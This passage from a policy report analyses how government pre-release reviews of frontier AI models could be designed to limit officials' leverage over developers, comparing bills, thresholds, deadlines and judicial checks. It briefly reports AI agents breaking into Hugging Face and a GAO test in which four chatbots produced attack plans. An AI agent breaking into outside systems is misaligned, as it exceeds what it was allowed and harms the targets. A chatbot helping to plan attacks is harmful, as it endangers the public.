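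Samsung took that route early, launching its Galaxy S24 phones in China in January 2024 with features that ran on Baidu's model, which was already on the list. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant features, in the United States in October 2024, using its own models and, for some requests, ChatGPT. It could not offer ChatGPT in China, and its own models had no filing number. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI on iPhones there. At the end of 2025 Chinese customers still did not have the features, while Huawei and other domestic competitors sold phones with built-in AI assistants.

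Part of the delay may have been technical, because Apple wanted to run its own models alongside Alibaba's. But the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the application had stalled at the regulator because of the trade war with the United States. If so, Chinese officials were using delay as leverage, as American developers fear their own government will. They never refused Apple, so it had no decision to challenge, and the delayed features had nothing to do with tariffs.

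## Designing a review that is hard to misuse

When the White House asks a developer to delay a release, it is as free to stall as Chinese officials were with Apple. Rules could prevent such stalling, but the people proposing them disagree about what a review is for.

### Four positions

The administration wants to keep review voluntary. Trump told reporters in September that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). His main worry is losing the American lead over China. That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace of development. Trump answered that such regulation would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the president's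 AI task force, told an interviewer that he wanted candid talks that keep the government informed without "holding people back" (MeriTalk, 2026). Under this approach, officials learn what is coming and the company decides when to release it. But if officials have no formal power to delay a release, there are also no rules governing how they act when they delay one anyway.

Others want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test the most advanced models. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, developers could not release a model until they had shown that it complied. Blumenthal complained that companies had "rushed to market" with products they had barely tested. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand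 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that officials can weigh harms against benefits when dangers are ordinary, but that some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent, so officials should take a model down first and argue about it later.

Supporters of outside auditors doubt that officials or lawmakers can keep up with AI. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, wants the government to license competing private verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

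A fourth group would give officials a narrow power to block models, with its limits set in statute. Anthropic takes this position, which is understandable given its experience over the summer. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but not so tightly that officials never use it.

### Two bills with an emergency brake

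In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that combines outside auditors with a limited blocking power. Under *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes this as a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and tell the secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

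Anthropic's version became public on 16 October, when Politico published a draft the company had been showing to congressional offices. It sets a similar threshold for harm. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

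| | Scheme in force in 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Nobody under the June order; Commerce used export law | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Energy Department |
| What they must show | Not specified | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk, proved to the judge | Nothing; the developer must show that it complies |
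| Who examines the developer | NSA, CAISI and others, by agreement | Licensed private verifiers | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Energy Department |
| If officials do nothing | Not specified | The model goes on sale | The model goes on sale | The model stays off the market |

The last row matters most for leverage. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could delay a model just by being slow, but under the two in the middle, to stop a model they would have to act and give reasons.

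### A threshold that developers can see

The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can work out before training starts whether its model will be covered, and officials cannot quietly change the threshold to target one company. Under the Senate bill, they could not change it at all without a vote in Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

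The computing threshold is weak because the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer might distil a smaller model from a larger one, stay below the line and still have a capable hacking tool, which the NSA's benchmark would catch. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that David Sacks has the opposite worry, that setting the public line too low would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

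A review can use a public computing threshold as a rough first screen and keep its benchmark secret. To guard against changes aimed at one company, officials could give the Government Accountability Office a dated copy of the secret pass mark before any developer submits a model. This would cost almost nothing, and if a developer later suspected that the mark had changed, the office could check from outside the executive branch.

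### Equal treatment of comparable models

A rule on equal treatment would require officials to run the same tests on every model above the threshold and to explain in writing why they held one model and not another with similar results. In June, it would have forced them to explain why they stopped Mythos 5 but left the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber alone.

This rule is hard to apply because officials could still cite a narrow gap in scores or a reported jailbreak to justify treating two developers differently. They would also have to reveal one company's confidential results to explain their decision to the other, so an auditor with access to both files should probably make the comparison. Officials can also treat the developers equally by holding both models, which is fair to the companies but bad for their customers.

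The FRONTIER Act only partly protects against misuse. If the secretary has published test methods, he must apply them and attach the results before making a final finding. But he doesn't have to publish any methods, and he can issue a first, provisional order without a technical assessment.

### A deadline and what happens when it passes

Under a binding deadline with automatic clearance, a developer may release its model if officials have not objected in time. This is the most direct limit on the government's leverage, but it also lets dangerous models through when testing is slow.

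Suppose testers review 100 models, ten of which are dangerous enough to justify a hold. By day 30 they have finished 81 of the 90 harmless models but only six of the ten dangerous ones, because strange results take longer to sort out. Thirteen reviews are still open, nine of harmless models and four of dangerous ones, and officials can't yet tell which are which. Suppose another 30 days would let testers finish three of the four dangerous cases.

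| Rule on day 30 (illustrative) | Dangerous models released untested | Harmless models held longer | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic clearance | 4 | 0 | 30 days |
| One 30-day extension, then automatic clearance | 1 | 9 | 60 days |
| No deadline | 0 | 9 | No limit |

The extension looks like a good compromise, but how much leverage it leaves depends on who grants it. In the earlier worked example, a developer would concede at most $200 million to escape a hold that was sure to end on day 30. If it saw a 13 per cent chance of an extension, matching the 13 open reviews, it would concede up to about $260 million. If the officials it was negotiating with could extend the hold at will, and it expected them to, it would concede up to $650 million. So someone who is not negotiating with the developer should decide on extensions.

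The harm the four untested models would do depends partly on whether officials can recall them. Automatic clearance suits hosted models fairly well because they can be withdrawn, and a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, so if officials ever decide to review them, treating an unfinished test as a pass would be reckless.

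Officials should also need new evidence to recall a model they have cleared, because clearance could otherwise be worthless. Under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on substantially the same facts as the first.

Both sides would also try to exploit the deadline. Testers short of time might order a hold on day 29 just to be safe, and a developer might answer their questions slowly, hoping time would run out. Pausing the clock only while the developer owes an answer to a written question would mostly solve the second problem. The first comes mainly from having too few testers. Without a deadline, a shortage of testers makes developers wait, but with automatic clearance it puts the public at risk, so Congress shouldn't set such a deadline without funding enough testers to meet it.

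### Written reasons

Written reasons give the developer something specific to fix or dispute, and make it harder for officials to switch to a better justification later. They would have held officials to one explanation of the June order against Anthropic instead of five.

An official who has to write down a factual basis can't act within an hour, and a detailed account of a flaw could help attackers until the developer fixes it. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require only a preliminary basis for a provisional order, but the facts and principal reasons for a final order. The secretary would send Congress a copy of either within three days, with a classified annex if necessary, and publish the final order with redactions. He would not have to publish provisional orders, though, so customers could lose a model for up to 45 days without an official explanation.

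### An independent reviewer

The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting an assessor between developers and the deciding agencies. It suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for government use. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a rejected water utility could cite those criteria to contest the decision.

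These centres have the advantage of not depending on AI companies for money. But the federation's plan has the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, designate them. They would be well placed to notice technical mistakes but would struggle to resist pressure from the Pentagon, the kind Anthropic had most reason to fear.

Private auditors have the opposite problem, because the developers pay them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors on those terms to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Cimino replied that the company was still looking at ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing, which reduces that risk but gives the Commerce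 Department leverage over the auditors, because a verifier that fears losing its licence may not want to contradict the secretary.

CAISI could do this work if it were safer from interference. An early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's package had CAISI certifying outside auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July version gave that job to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary. The separate House bill to make CAISI permanent would protect its findings from the White House only if Congress also gave its director a fixed term and let the centre publish without permission.

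### A judge, before or after

Requiring a court to approve a hold would be the strongest protection for developers, because officials would have to convince someone who does not work for the president. It is also slow, and most judges have never had to assess a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft would require the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

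Cimino compared the plan to urgent workplace-safety cases, in which officials go to court and a judge acts quickly. Mowshowitz pointed out that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, which is close to taking the product down first. He also thought the harm threshold was too high after the events of the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The break-in would not have met the threshold, because nobody died and the damage was well short of $1 billion. Cimino said the threshold came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

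Bullock also thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he offered the best defence of it. In a comment collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that weakening the shutdown power might make sense if you don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly, because it would be one of the easiest provisions for a president with a grudge to abuse.

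Under the FRONTIER Act, judges get involved much later. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 more days to hold it and decide. He must hand over everything he relied on and prove his case, but his own department runs the hearing. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, although he can follow it with a 90-day final order and renew that on fresh findings. No court can suspend a provisional order before the final order is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Every 2026 hold of known length would have ended before a judge could review it.

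American surveillance law suggests something in between. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve spying on a foreign agent at once, but must apply within seven days to a special court that is used to handling classified evidence. If the same rule had applied to AI models, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order to a judge by June 19, a week before Lutnick first loosened it. A week is not long to prepare a technical case, and judges may defer to officials on security, as two of three did in the Pentagon case. But officials would know from the start that a judge would read their evidence.

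None of these safeguards helps if officials can use a different law. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter relied instead on the threat from foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same. Anthropic's draft would stop other departments from suspending a model, but the Commerce Department runs export controls, and Cimino wrote that the draft does not replace them. Keeping those controls answers Hashim's complaint that the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. But neither text clearly prevents the government from using export controls as it did against Anthropic. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to specify what happens when officials have both export and safety concerns about the same model.

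### Conditions that have nothing to do with the risk

A ban on unrelated conditions would give a developer a rule to cite if an official brought up shares in the company, a lawsuit or a cheaper contract during a review. Violations would be hard to prove, because officials would not put such demands in the order.

The FRONTIER Act limits unrelated demands indirectly, and rather well. Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the risk has gone, and has 14 days to answer a request to do so. Officials could not add a demand later without new grounds. They could write an unrelated demand into the original order, but Congress would see it. The Act does not stop a nervous developer from volunteering extra concessions, as Anthropic did with computing power for government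 research.

A cooling-off rule would go further by barring officials and a developer from starting talks on investments, settlements or new contracts until the review is over. OpenAI's discussions about a government stake, which became public while GPT-5.6 was in preview, would have had to wait, or at least pause for two weeks. The rule would inconvenience developers that sell to the government year-round, so it would need an exception for existing contracts. It would also protect honest officials, who now have no good way to show that a review and a deal discussed in the same week are unconnected.

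### The accord, the task force and Congress

For now the government is relying on promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies would choose their own auditors, and Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common method of testing. The auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

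On 3 December the White House announced the first dates, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how their controls will work. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

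Good auditors could reduce officials' leverage over developers, because a developer could answer suspicions with the auditors' findings. The accord could also increase that leverage. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it gives officials a grievance, and they decide what counts as keeping such a general promise. Clayton has said the government should be "the cop on the beat" and that his task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

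Trump created that task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, which would make them due on 1 February 2027. According to CNA, the White House said the group was formally established for 120 days at its first meeting, on 15 October, which would make them due on 12 February. Sacks is leading its study of risks. Nothing public suggests that the group is working on limits to the government's power to delay a release.

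Congress might act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. None of the eleven related bills that the House Science Committee had approved had reached the floor by then. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, will take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks. She commissioned the GAO test in which investigators got attack plans out of four chatbots, and has raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

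That test would be a poor basis for approving models. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the products. More importantly, all four products failed. If a law kept every model that fails off the market, officials would have to excuse some of them or stop all sales, and choosing whom to excuse would give the government a great deal of leverage over developers. A mandatory test therefore needs a standard that a careful developer can meet.

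### A checklist for judging a review

These questions apply to any government's review. Secrecy is an acceptable answer if someone outside the executive can check what officials are keeping secret.

1. Which law allows the delay, and have officials named it in writing? If it was only a request, what did they say would happen if the developer refused?
2. Could the developer have known in advance that its model would be covered?
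3. On what date did officials get access, when must they finish, and may the developer release the model the day after?
4. Did the testers have the time, the access and a version close enough to the final product to find a real danger?
5. What specific harm did officials name at the start, and is it still the reason they give?
6. Did anyone check whether models already on sale can do the same thing?
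7. Who employs and pays the testers, and can the person who wants the hold change their findings?
8. Did officials say at the beginning what would end the hold, and did they end it when the developer had done that?
9. Did they ask for anything they would still want if the model were harmless?
10. How did they treat a similar model from a developer they like better, or like less?
11. Who outside the department can overturn the decision, and can they do it before the hold would have ended anyway?
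12. Can officials reimpose the hold without new evidence?
13. Once the model is out, can the public see the dates, the reasons and at least a summary of the results?
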